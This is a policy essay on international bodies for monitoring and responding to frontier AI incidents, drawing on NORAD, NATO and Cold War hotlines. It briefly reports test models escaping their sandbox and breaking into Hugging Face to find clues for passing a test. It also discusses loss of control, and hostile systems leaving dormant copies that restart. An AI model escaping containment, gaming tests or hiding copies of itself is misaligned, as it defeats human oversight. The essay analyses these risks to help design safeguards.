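# International institutions for monitoring and responding to frontier AI incidents

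## What is a frontier AI incident, and what could an international body do about one?

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems causes serious harm, or comes close to causing it, through malfunction, unauthorized action, misuse or theft. Such an event can easily involve several countries. The company that runs the system may be in one, the rented computers in a second and the victims in a third, and none of the three governments sees the whole incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argues for cooperation on the grounds that misuse incidents have increased steeply, many of the risks are too large for one country or company to handle, and rivals can share much of what they learn from safety research without losing much competitive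 advantage. Governments find it much harder to share news of an accident still in progress than research findings, because the news names a company and might expose a security hole that is still open.

### The terms

Definitions of frontier AI tend to be relative because the most advanced systems keep changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by experts from more than 30 countries, uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems. Lawmakers need a measurable definition. California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. State officials must reconsider that definition every year from 2027.

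An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little or no human oversight. An agent can cause damage directly, whereas a chatbot's answers mostly cause damage only when a person acts on them.

The standard vocabulary for AI incidents comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. An agent wiping a hospital's patient records would be an incident, while a near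 miss, such as an administrator stopping the agent a minute before it wiped them, would be a hazard. Incidents and hazards can each be classed as "serious", and the most severe category is the AI disaster, which may exceed a society's capacity to cope.

The definition of a frontier AI incident given above includes close calls, so it covers events on both sides of the OECD's line. Much of the law leaves close calls out. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases, also includes near harm. The wider definition seems right for an international body, because the most useful warning comes before anyone is hurt. But nobody has settled what counts as a near miss, and a loose rule would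 flood the body with trivial reports. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a way around this problem. Before releasing a system, a company would write down its argument that the system poses no threat to national security, and any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident.

Ortega's scheme covers only publicly released systems, and Sidhu and colleagues limit incident monitoring to what happens after deployment. Both limits now look too narrow, since one of the models in the best-known incident of 2026 was unreleased and being tested. The definition of frontier AI therefore has to include systems that only their developers use.

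"Loss of control" is even harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a much lower threshold, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A workable definition between these two is that a system acts outside its authorized scope and its operators cannot reliably stop or correct it. This excludes an agent that exceeds its scope but stops on command.

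### Five kinds of event

A body designed around one kind of incident may be nearly useless for another, so it helps to keep five apart.

An AI agent may act without authorization. In July 2026, Conger reported in *Autonomous Threat* that two OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills had escaped their sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, apparently looking for clues to passing the test.

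Misuse by a non-state group is different because people give the orders. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for passing incidents to other countries on ten cases, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Under those rules, the plot needed no international response. Much misuse may well remain police work inside one country.

Stealing a model means stealing its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that hold what it has learned. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model to a server abroad. Nobody is hurt that day, but the thief can now run the model on private hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it, and remove its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes users doing this with models whose weights are public.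 Under SB 53, the theft becomes a "critical safety incident" only once it results in death or bodily injury, by which time a warning to other countries would be of limited use.

A developer may also discover a dangerous capability before release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to only a small group of organizations so that they could prepare their defences. Nothing had gone wrong, and there were weeks to warn people. Deciding whom to warn is difficult because hospitals and banks abroad often run the same vulnerable software as those at home.

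Finally, one state may mistake another's AI failure for an attack. For example, an AI agent being tested in one country might stray into the network of a rival's defence ministry, where analysts could read its probing as preparation for war. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, note that days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in and OpenAI's statement that its models were behind it. Between two hostile militaries, such a delay would be dangerous. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposed AI bodies, describes a proposal by Scharre, Horowitz, Khan and others for an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. The agreement would aim to lower the risk of accidental escalation and make it clearer whether any human intended what an autonomous system did.

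### Six functions, and what each costs

An international body's role could range from keeping a list of phone numbers up to date to ordering a data centre to be disconnected from the network. The table lists six functions in order of increasing commitment.

| Function | What members do | What a state gives up | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Named offices send and answer warnings | Staff time, and the excuse that no message arrived | Somewhere to ask "is this yours?" before guessing |
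| Notification duty | Companies and states report defined events within a set time | The choice of whether and when to admit an accident | Warnings that do not depend on goodwill |
| Pooled monitoring | Members send data to a common centre, or see the same data at the same time | Some secrecy about its companies, and about how much its own sensors can detect | A view of activity outside its borders |
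| Joint assessment | Analysts reach a shared judgement of what happened, how serious it is and who or what caused it | Sole control of the official account | A finding that other states may believe, including a finding of innocence |
| Coordinated response | Each government acts under its own law, to a common plan | Some freedom to act alone, or to do nothing | Action against servers and companies that its own orders cannot reach |
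| Joint command | One commander directs resources of several states under rules agreed in advance | Case-by-case consent to the actions those rules cover | Speed |

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A company in country A runs an agent that looks for security flaws in its customers' software. One night the agent finds a password in a customer's files and uses it to enter the network of a hospital in country B, where it copies data and starts changing access settings. By two in the morning, doctors cannot open patient records. Technicians in B know only that the traffic comes from rented servers in A.

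With an incident channel, B's cybersecurity agency calls a named office in A and asks whether the intruder is theirs. The office may not know, and may have to start calling companies. Even so, A learns that something on its territory has gone wrong, and B has a reason to wait before treating the intrusion as an act of state. How much B can rely on A's answer depends on how much it trusts A.

Under a notification duty, the message should travel the other way, from the company to its own government and then from that government to B. Ortega proposes the first step for the United States, with a limit of 24 hours. For the second step, SB 53 allows California officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. The hospital intrusion might not even qualify under that law, unless someone was physically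 harmed or the agent had deceived its own developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a lower threshold for reporting. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), it gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The hospital would have discovered the intrusion itself by either deadline, so a duty with deadlines that long mostly protects other hospitals that might be attacked later.

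Pooled monitoring could be quicker. A common centre that received the company's activity logs, the cloud provider's traffic records and the hospital's alarms might match them within hours, and might notice the same agent at a clinic in country C. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an AI incident are scattered among developers, cloud providers and the firms that build on their models, so nobody sees them all. This is the strongest argument for pooling. But automatic feeds would not be enough, and the centre would still need people, such as hospital staff, to report problems. The same paper cites a study of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

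The next question is whether the agent strayed, a criminal hijacked it, or somebody in A's intelligence service directed it at B. In a joint assessment, analysts from both countries examine the same logs and sign one conclusion. They would also need a common scale of seriousness. Gomez and colleagues would escalate events whose containment needs several countries, issue an alert when sharing information or offering help is enough, and discard the rest. If the company could no longer control its agent, their rules would require escalating the hospital case at once, before anyone had confirmed harm to a patient. A joint assessment is uncomfortable for A because foreign analysts read a leading company's logs, but it is also A's best chance of convincing B that the intrusion was an accident.

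In a coordinated response, A orders the company to stop the agent and cancel its passwords, B isolates the hospital network, and C searches its own clinic for copies. Each government uses its own legal powers, and the common plan mostly sets the order of these steps. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which halts the incident, from neutralization, which removes the threat, and warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies that restart once the restrictions are lifted. B should therefore not reconnect the hospital until C has finished its search.

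Under joint command, an officer with pre-delegated authority, who might be a citizen of B, could disconnect the servers in A without asking A's ministers. NORAD, the US-Canadian air-defence command, is a working example of shared command in another field. Joint command would save time, which matters because Gruetzemacher thinks some losses of control could unfold faster than people can decide. But the servers may also carry other customers, perhaps another hospital, and a false alarm would cut them off needlessly. It is hard to imagine A giving a foreign officer that power to protect one hospital's records. A might agree if an AI system were spreading across many countries, because, as Gruetzemacher observes, states that don't coordinate may violate one another's sovereignty to contain it.

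### Incident monitoring and treaty verification

Suppose A and B had also signed a treaty that capped the computing power either could use to train a model. Checking that each side kept to the cap would be verification. Incident monitoring means looking for things going wrong, whether or not anyone has broken an agreement. The hospital intrusion would be an incident even though it wouldn't breach the cap, while a secret training run above the cap would breach the treaty but might never hurt anybody. (Gruetzemacher and others who write about incident response use "verification" differently, to mean confirming that an alarm is real.)

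The same instruments can serve both purposes. A meter on a data centre's chips could show a runaway agent's burst of activity or an undeclared training run. Institutions overlap as well. *International AI Institutions* puts bodies that enforce limits in one family, with the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the usual model, and bodies for early warning and emergency response in another. Yet it also names the IAEA's 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a promising model for early warning. The review found many proposals for enforcement and rather few for emergencies. Some proposals combine the two. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends cross-border networks to track AI progress and warn of risks early, and lists the IAEA's verification system among its precedents.

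Combining incident reporting with treaty verification could discourage reporting. A government that has had an accident usually wants help, or at least wants others to believe it was an accident, while a government cheating on a treaty wants nobody to look. Treaty inspectors therefore have to assume concealment and need a right to intrude, but an incident system can rely largely on voluntary reports if reporting is safe. Civil aviation investigates near misses on a no-blame principle for this reason, and under the European code a company that reports a serious incident is not admitting wrongdoing by doing so. If the same logs could later prove a treaty violation, governments would have a motive to send fewer of them. The two functions can never be fully separated, because B cannot just take A's word that the agent strayed. But A would hand over the agent's logs more readily if B's treaty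 inspectors had no right to read them.

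## How does NORAD let two countries share sensors, warning and command?

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a military headquarters in Colorado through which the United States and Canada watch the skies over both countries and direct fighter aircraft under a single commander. Morrison, Charron and Fergusson (2026), in *Action-Reaction*, a threat assessment for a Canadian defence institute, call it the only binational defence organization in the world. "Binational" means the headquarters belongs to both states, and Americans and Canadians serve in the same chain of command. Governments usually prefer bilateral cooperation, in which two national forces help each other and each keeps its own commander. NORAD is therefore rare evidence about joint command, the most demanding of the six functions an international body might perform.

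### Origins and missions

In the 1950s the shortest route for a Soviet bomber to most American cities crossed the Arctic and then Canada. Canada had the land where radars could detect the bombers early, and the United States had most of the fighters and the money. *NORAD Is Missing a Part of the Watch* (Sheehan, 2019), a Canadian officer's staff-college paper, says the two air forces had cooperated under separate commands for about ten years and had run into the limits of that arrangement. The joint headquarters opened in September 1957, and officers ran the shared command for eight months before the governments signed the agreement behind it on 12 May 1958.

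Long-range missiles soon changed NORAD's role, because fighters could not stop them. According to Morrison and colleagues, the two countries cut back their air defences in the 1960s, and NORAD's main task became to warn of an attack early enough for the United States to retaliate. Cruise missiles, which fly low like small aircraft, made fighters important again in the 1980s. An air-defence treaty published by the Government of Canada set out a new chain of radars, the North Warning System, with 13 long-range and 39 short-range stations across northern Alaska, northern Canada and the Labrador coast.

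Until 2006 the agreement always had an expiry date. By NORAD's count, the two governments had renewed it nine times by then and had substantially rewritten it only in 1975, 1981 and 1996. The version now in force, the Government of Canada's *Agreement on the North American Aerospace Defense Command*, has no end date, but the parties must review it at least every four years. Charron and Fergusson (2014), in *NORAD in Perpetuity?*, saw an advantage in having no end date, since earlier renewals had brought uncertainty and political irritation. They also noted that the first review passed in complete public silence.

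The 2006 agreement gives NORAD three missions, which require quite different commitments from each state. Aerospace warning means detecting and confirming an attack by aircraft, missile or space vehicle and telling both governments. Aerospace control goes further, because NORAD also directs the fighters that police the two countries' airspace. Maritime warning, added in 2006, gives NORAD a much smaller role. NORAD combines information about ships approaching the continent, but national authorities do the watching, as the Canadian Naval Review points out, and national commands decide how to respond to a suspicious ship.

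### From a hot plume to a phone call

When a ballistic missile is launched from Russia, infrared sensors on American satellites high above the equator can detect the heat of its exhaust within a minute or so. Computers use a series of these readings to work out where the missile started and roughly where it is going. By the time its engines stop, a few minutes after launch, the missile is climbing into view of ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England. The radar echoes give a more exact path and a likely target.

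Warning crews want both satellite and radar to detect an attack before they report it with high confidence. They call this rule dual phenomenology because the two sensors rely on different physical phenomena. The satellite detects the rocket's heat, and the radar detects radio waves that bounce off it. Something that causes a false reading in one is therefore unlikely to cause one in the other at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that each system produced a convincing false missile detection in one hour out of every 1,000. A crew that relied on just one system would see a false attack about every six weeks. If the errors were independent, both systems would be wrong in the same hour only once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years.

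The rule helps only if the two streams of data are independent. If both pass through one computer, a fault in that computer can falsify both. The rule also leaves political leaders less time to respond, because they must wait for the radar. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take far less. An attacker may also choose a route that one kind of sensor covers badly. Morrison and colleagues describe a Russian weapon, still in development, that would travel part of an orbit and approach from the south, when most of the sensors face north.

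Next, someone has to judge what the readings mean, sometimes using information that sensors can't provide. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and its readings looked like a mass missile attack. The Canadian Air Marshal Roy Slemon, who was in charge at NORAD that day, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, so Slemon concluded that an attack was unlikely.

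NORAD's commander then provides warning and attack assessment to the governments of both the United States and Canada, as General Gregory Guillot, who holds the post, told the US Senate. The Canadian government doesn't have to ask the United States what American satellites have detected, because Canadian officers work in the room where the data arrive.

If a ballistic missile is launched, NORAD's only role is to report it. US Northern Command, a purely American headquarters, is responsible for any attempt to shoot it down, and the US president decides whether to retaliate. In *Why Canada Needs to Walk Away from NORAD*, Wark (2026) estimates that the president would have about twenty minutes to decide and complains that Canadian leaders would have no part in the decision, although Toronto is about 700 kilometres downwind of Chicago.

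NORAD handles every step of the response to an unidentified aircraft. A radar station picks up the plane, controllers check it against flight plans and radio signals, and if they still can't identify it, they send fighters to look. Most of these flights end with the fighters escorting the plane until it turns away. In July 2024, American and Canadian aircraft together met Chinese and Russian planes off Alaska, according to a photo caption in O'Connor (2026), *US-Canada Military Feud Creates New Options for China and Russia*.

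### Who commands, and what each state has kept

NORAD's commander answers to two governments, through the chief of the defence staff in Canada and the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff in the United States. Both governments must approve the appointment of the commander and deputy, who must come from different countries. The agreement does not specify which country supplies the commander, but Canada's Department of National Defence explains that by tradition an American commands and a Canadian is deputy. The deputy takes command when the commander is absent, so a Canadian can direct American fighters over the United States.

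The two states have delegated operational control, which the agreement defines as authority to direct, coordinate and control the operational activities of forces made available to NORAD. Each government still chooses which forces to make available, and the commander cannot discipline a pilot of the other country, reorganize a squadron or decide how it trains. The commander and deputy also remain subject to their own countries' laws and policies, so a Canadian deputy never has to carry out an order that Canadian law forbids.

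| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Whether North America is under attack from the air or space | NORAD's commander, who reports the assessment to both governments |
| Which of the available fighters to send, and where | NORAD's commander, under plans that both governments have approved |
| Whether fighters may cross the border for a time | Commanders with operational control |
| Whether a unit changes its home base for good | The government that owns the unit |
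| How to deal with a suspicious ship | National commands |
| Whether to shoot at a ballistic missile | The United States |
| Whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons | The US president |

NORAD can act quickly because, under the agreement, the two governments approve its procedures in advance. The procedures must also be ready for quick use in an emergency. This gives commanders pre-delegated authority over a short list of actions. For example, a commander can move a Canadian squadron to Alaska without asking the Canadian cabinet, because the cabinet's representatives approved such moves years ago. National leaders decide anything the procedures don't cover.

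The arrangement is also unequal. The United States provides the early-warning satellites and most of the money. Canada contributes territory, radar sites, aircraft and people, and in return gets a view of the continent's airspace that it could never afford alone. The United States has not offered Canada a veto over the use of American forces.

### When the arrangement came under strain

On the evening of 22 October 1962, as President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba, US forces went to a higher state of alert, and NORAD asked Canada to raise the alert of its air-defence units to match. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker refused to give immediate approval. An American envoy had briefed him only about two hours before Kennedy spoke, and he thought the alliance entitled Canada to proper consultation. His defence minister, Douglas Harkness, quietly ordered most of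 the measures anyway. Diefenbaker formally approved the change on 24 October.

This seems to be partly a failure of joint command and partly proof that the safeguard works. Canada had kept the power to decide whether to put its forces on alert, and when the prime minister used that power, the joint commander could not overrule him. But Canadian units got ready anyway, because the officers and the minister felt more bound to their American colleagues than the prime minister did. A government that joins such a command may find its formal veto harder to use than it expected.

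The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had nothing to do with politics. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning computers, and screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles.

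On 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber headquarters showed two incoming missiles, and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty computer chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other command posts. Those messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip was putting twos where zeros belonged. The same thing happened three days later.

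In both cases the fault lay downstream of the sensors. The rule about two kinds of sensor does not protect against such faults by itself, because a screen that shows a false attack can also show false confirmation. Each alarm ended because people could check directly with the original sources. The Air Force later built a separate site for testing software, to keep test data off the live system. Any centre that pools warnings from many places needs both precautions, because a mistake at the centre reaches every member at once.

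The attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed a different weakness. NORAD's radars and routines were directed at bombers coming from abroad, but the hijacked airliners took off inside the United States. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, found that air-defence controllers had about nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking before the aircraft hit the World Trade Center, and no useful notice of the other three. Civil air-traffic controllers had the information, but the procedure for passing it on was designed for a traditional hijacking, in which the plane stays visible, the hijackers make demands and officials have time to telephone up one chain of command and down another. An order permitting pilots to shoot reached NORAD only after the last airliner had crashed.

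A Canadian general, Rick Findley, was directing operations at NORAD's underground centre in Colorado that morning. Nobody seems to have suggested that his nationality slowed anything down, which is some evidence that the integrated staff worked well. The missing link was between the military and a civilian agency within one country, and four decades of binational cooperation had not built it.

Fighters began patrolling over major cities on the evening of the attacks, in a mission called Operation Noble Eagle. NAADSN's *NORADat65 Event Report* (2023) says the mission dominated NORAD's attention until about 2010. The two countries' civil aviation bodies already had radar data on flights inside the continent, but they began sending it to NORAD only after the attacks, so that its staff could see those flights too.

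Canada set a limit of its own in February 2005, when Prime Minister Paul Martin's government declined to join the American ballistic missile defence system. The refusal might have split NORAD, since intercepting a missile depends on detecting it first. But the two governments had already amended the NORAD agreement in August 2004 to let NORAD pass its warnings to the American commands in charge of missile defence, and the 2006 text keeps that arrangement. A Canadian officer may therefore help to detect a missile but has no say in whether to fire at it. The compromise has lasted more than twenty years, though it means that Canada supports a system it refused to join and gave up any influence over how that system works.

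In early 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted over Alaska, western Canada and the continental United States before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD had tracked this balloon, but General Glen VanHerck, its commander at the time, admitted that it had missed earlier ones, which he called a gap in awareness. American intelligence agencies had only pieced together those flights later. NORAD's radars could often receive echoes from such objects, but their software filtered out slow ones so that operators looking for bombers didn't have to check every bird and weather balloon.

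NORAD then loosened the filters, and within days it was finding objects it couldn't identify. American fighters shot down three of them between 10 and 12 February, including one over Canada's Yukon territory with the approval of both Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Joe Biden. Biden later said that the three were most likely private or research balloons. Loosening a filter reduces missed threats but increases false alarms, and NORAD had moved abruptly from missing threats to raising false alarms. Forecast International's *NORAD's Two Paths Amid Modernization* mentions further harmless balloons since then, over Utah and Colorado.

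### The cyber mission NORAD never got

NORAD had already expanded from bombers to missiles, hijackers and ships, so warning of cyberattacks looked like an obvious next step. The two countries share electricity lines, pipelines and banks, so an attack on one side of the border can do damage on the other. Sheehan complained in 2019 that they had no common cyber-defence policy and no joint plan for the consequences of an attack on the shared power grid.

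In 2015 the commanders of NORAD and US Cyber Command, the American military's headquarters for computer warfare, discussed closer binational work. According to Sheehan, they saw benefits but concluded that each country first had to improve its own response. *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?* (DeGering, 2016) described three possible roles for NORAD and recommended that it start by seeking unrestricted participation in the national conferences officials hold during a serious cyber event. This modest step would have required neither new sensors nor the power to act, but Sheehan reports little interest in even the staff work.

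In 2016 the two countries agreed that NORAD should defend its own networks on both sides of the border, and wrote a joint plan to do it. The Network for Strategic Analysis's *An Opportunity for NORAD Modernization in a Joint CA-US Cyber Component* later proposed a standing unit inside NORAD that would issue early warnings, protect NORAD's systems and act as a hub for government agencies and companies. Guillot's statement to the Senate still lists only the original three missions.

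Adding cyber was much harder than adding ships. DeGering names two drawbacks: the difficulty of sharing information between American and Canadian cyber agencies, and the risk of making Cyber Command's own operations less effective. Sheehan adds national caveats, which are each country's restrictions on what its people may pass on or do, and officials' preference for bilateral dealings. I would not expect better organization alone to solve these problems. A radar track of a Russian bomber reveals little about the country that owns the radar, but a report of a cyber intrusion can reveal an unpatched weakness at a power company or a secret method for watching the intruder. Much of the evidence also belongs to private firms.

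Sheehan thinks the Noble Eagle patrols, which bring together military and civilian bodies, are a good model. He also observes that analysts usually have more time to identify a cyber event than controllers have with a stray airliner, which somewhat weakens his case. Governments accepted a joint commander for air defence because a bomber attack would leave them no time to consult. If a cyber event leaves them a day to consult, most of the reason for sharing command disappears, but the reasons for sharing warnings remain.

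### NATO's looser version

NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, runs the other large shared air defence system. Its members connect their radars and air-defence weapons under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, by tradition an American general. Allied Air Command in Ramstein, Germany, oversees the system day to day, and regional operations centres can order fighters from several countries into the air. Since 2004, other allies have taken turns guarding the airspace of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which lets these small members do without fighters of their own.

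Shared air defence can work well under pressure. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Polish and Dutch fighters responded, and the Dutch aircraft shot some of the drones down. An Italian surveillance plane helped track the drones, and German air-defence missiles in Poland were on alert.

NATO has a single chain of command, but its commanders' freedom is limited because each state decides which aircraft to contribute and may attach caveats. For example, a state may let its pilots identify and escort intruders but not fire except in self-defence. National governments also keep the decision to shoot down a hijacked civilian plane, and they differ on it. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down an airliner with innocent passengers aboard, whatever the hijackers intend. An allied commander therefore cannot assume that a German pilot can carry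 out an order that a pilot from another country could.

Because NORAD has only two members, it can settle most such differences in advance. NATO has to manage many sets of rules, and its planners must know before a crisis which aircraft can do what. But NATO's approach lets a state contribute usefully without accepting everything the others accept, and a quarrel between two members matters less when there are thirty others.

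### The quarrel of 2026

NORAD has only two members, and relations between them have been getting steadily worse. President Donald Trump has imposed tariffs on Canada and talked repeatedly of making it the 51st American state. As early as February 2025, the US commerce secretary reportedly told Canada's finance minister that Trump was reviewing NORAD. In *Kicking Canada out of Five Eyes and NORAD?*, Lagassé (2025) advised Canadians to take the remark seriously even if it was bluster.

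On 18 May 2026 the Pentagon paused its participation in the Permanent Joint Board on Defense, a group of US and Canadian military and civilian officials that dates from 1940. AP's *US pauses joint defense effort with Canada that dates to WWII* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the under-secretary responsible, accusing Canada of failing to make credible progress on its defence commitments. The timing puzzled many people because Canada had just reached NATO's old target of spending two per cent of national income on defence, as CityNews' *U.S. says it's pausing long-standing military board with Canada* (2026) reported.

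The board only gives advice, and no radar or fighter depends on it. It may not have been doing much even before the pause. Its last publicly reported meeting was in November 2024, according to Western Standard's *Pentagon suspends historic Canada-U.S. defence board amid growing tensions with Ottawa*. The pause could still do slow damage, because members of the board and of a military committee are responsible for the periodic reviews of the NORAD agreement, as Charron and Fergusson explained in 2014. In 2016 the board told NORAD to study new kinds of threat, including cyberattack. NORAD's daily work can go on for years without the board, but the two countries lose one of the places where they would agree to change that work.

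In June the US Army National Guard shelved an annual meeting of senior reserve officers from the two countries, according to The Canadian Press' *Joint Canada-U.S. military officer summit shelved* (2026), but it denied any link with Canada's hesitation over buying American F-35 fighters. The Washington Post's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth restricted military contacts with Canada in a classified memo in November. The Pentagon said that NORAD and intelligence sharing were exempt, and a Republican senator, Mike Rounds, said that the memo mainly discouraged informal and social contact. The article also cites an official from one of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence), who said that the Americans had shared less over the past year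 without formally signaling a change. Such a partnership would probably begin to weaken in this way, with one side sharing less without saying so, because even when an agreement obliges each side to share relevant information, the other can't easily notice what it didn't receive.

Meanwhile, Canada has committed 38 billion Canadian dollars over twenty years to modernizing its part of NORAD. Forecast International counts at least $145.7 million in the US Air Force's fiscal 2027 request for projects explicitly tied to NORAD. Forecast International calls the overall result a fragile stability. Charron told O'Connor that Russia and China would gain enough from uncertainty and slower decisions that they don't need to break NORAD apart.

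Wark thinks Canada should leave NORAD. He argues that the bomber threat has faded, since Russia has fewer bombers and has lost some to Ukrainian drones. He also argues that newer dangers such as sabotage and cyberattack require skills that NATO's European members have and NORAD lacks. His main concern is that tying Canada's defences to a neighbour whose president talks of annexing it puts Canadian sovereignty at risk. He would keep the shared early warning and the intelligence cooperation, and base the rest of Canada's defence on NATO. The proposal is serious, though he admits in *A 'dynamite' conversation about NORAD* that his title was meant to provoke.

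The military part of his case is the weakest. Morrison and colleagues point out that Russian bombers can now launch low-flying, hard-to-detect cruise missiles that reach the Arctic radar line from deep inside Russia. A smaller bomber fleet could therefore be more dangerous than the larger one was. Morrison and colleagues also doubt that Canada can afford to defend itself alone and warn that a weaker Canadian contribution might lead the United States to run continental defence by itself. The US ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, has already suggested that American jets might have to fly more often in Canadian airspace if Canada buys fewer F-35s. Several experts in Global News' *As Trump eyes Greenland, should Canada go it alone on Arctic security?* would rather wait for Trump's presidency to end.

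The sovereignty argument is harder to answer, because NORAD's design assumes that neither member is a threat to the other. Wark's remedy would separate warning from command, which is plausible because NORAD already does this for ships and ballistic missiles. But Wark concedes that he doesn't know whether the United States would keep sharing its satellite data with a partner that had just left the joint headquarters. Either government can leave the agreement on twelve months' written notice.

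## How have rivals and international agencies shared warnings without a joint command?

Rival governments have exchanged warnings since 1963 without giving each other any say over their armed forces. International agencies also share warnings among nearly 200 states. None of these arrangements has a commander like NORAD's, so they are probably a better guide than NORAD to what countries that distrust each other will accept.

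### Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts the Soviet ambassador's worry that the messenger who collected his telegrams would stop on the way to chat with a girl.

On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line, which cut the delay in their messages to minutes. The hotline was a teleprinter link that ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each side translated what it received. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the two countries ruled out voice because phone calls would rely too much on rapid translation. A written message gave leaders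 time to read carefully before they answered.

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged almost two dozen messages over their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* says the United States used it to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet's movements. Neither government has published a full list of when it used the hotline, so outsiders can't measure its value well. The hotline has no sensors to verify what leaders say, and they can lie over it as easily as through any other channel.

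The Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971, requires each side to notify the other immediately if an accident or unauthorized act involving one of its nuclear weapons might lead to a detonation and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless. Each side must report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. A government therefore has to tell its rival when it is unsure what its warning systems are detecting, which could help the rival understand why bombers are preparing to take off. But each government decides for itself whether the uncertainty is serious enough to report, and the agreement has no inspectors to check.

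The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely in the 1960s and sometimes collided. The agreement requires crews to keep clear of each other, signal what they are about to do, and refrain from simulated attacks such as aiming guns at a passing ship. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and officers from both navies meet each year to review the incidents. Neither navy had to share sensor data, because the crews had usually seen what happened. The meetings continued even when relations were at their worst in the 1980s, probably because naval officers ran them and kept them out of the newspapers. But the meetings couldn't settle political disputes, and in February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a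 right to be there.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and the centers began work in 1988. The hotline is reserved for heads of government, while the centers handle the routine notices that arms agreements require. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) calls this agreement a model of how technical risk reduction can survive extreme political tension.

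Russia and the United States have continued to notify each other of missile launches since they stopped exchanging data on their nuclear forces. In 2023 Russia stopped the data exchanges under New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The United States then withheld its own data, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). When a reporter asked about an American missile test in March, Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that the 1988 agreement on launch notices was working, according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). In May the Kremlin said it had notified the United States of a test of its Sarmat missile, as SpaceWar reported. A launch notice reveals very little, since the other side's satellites will see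 the missile anyway, and it lowers the risk that somebody will mistake a test for an attack. Data about a country's nuclear forces are more sensitive, and sharing them protects the sender less directly.

### The new year's watch in Colorado

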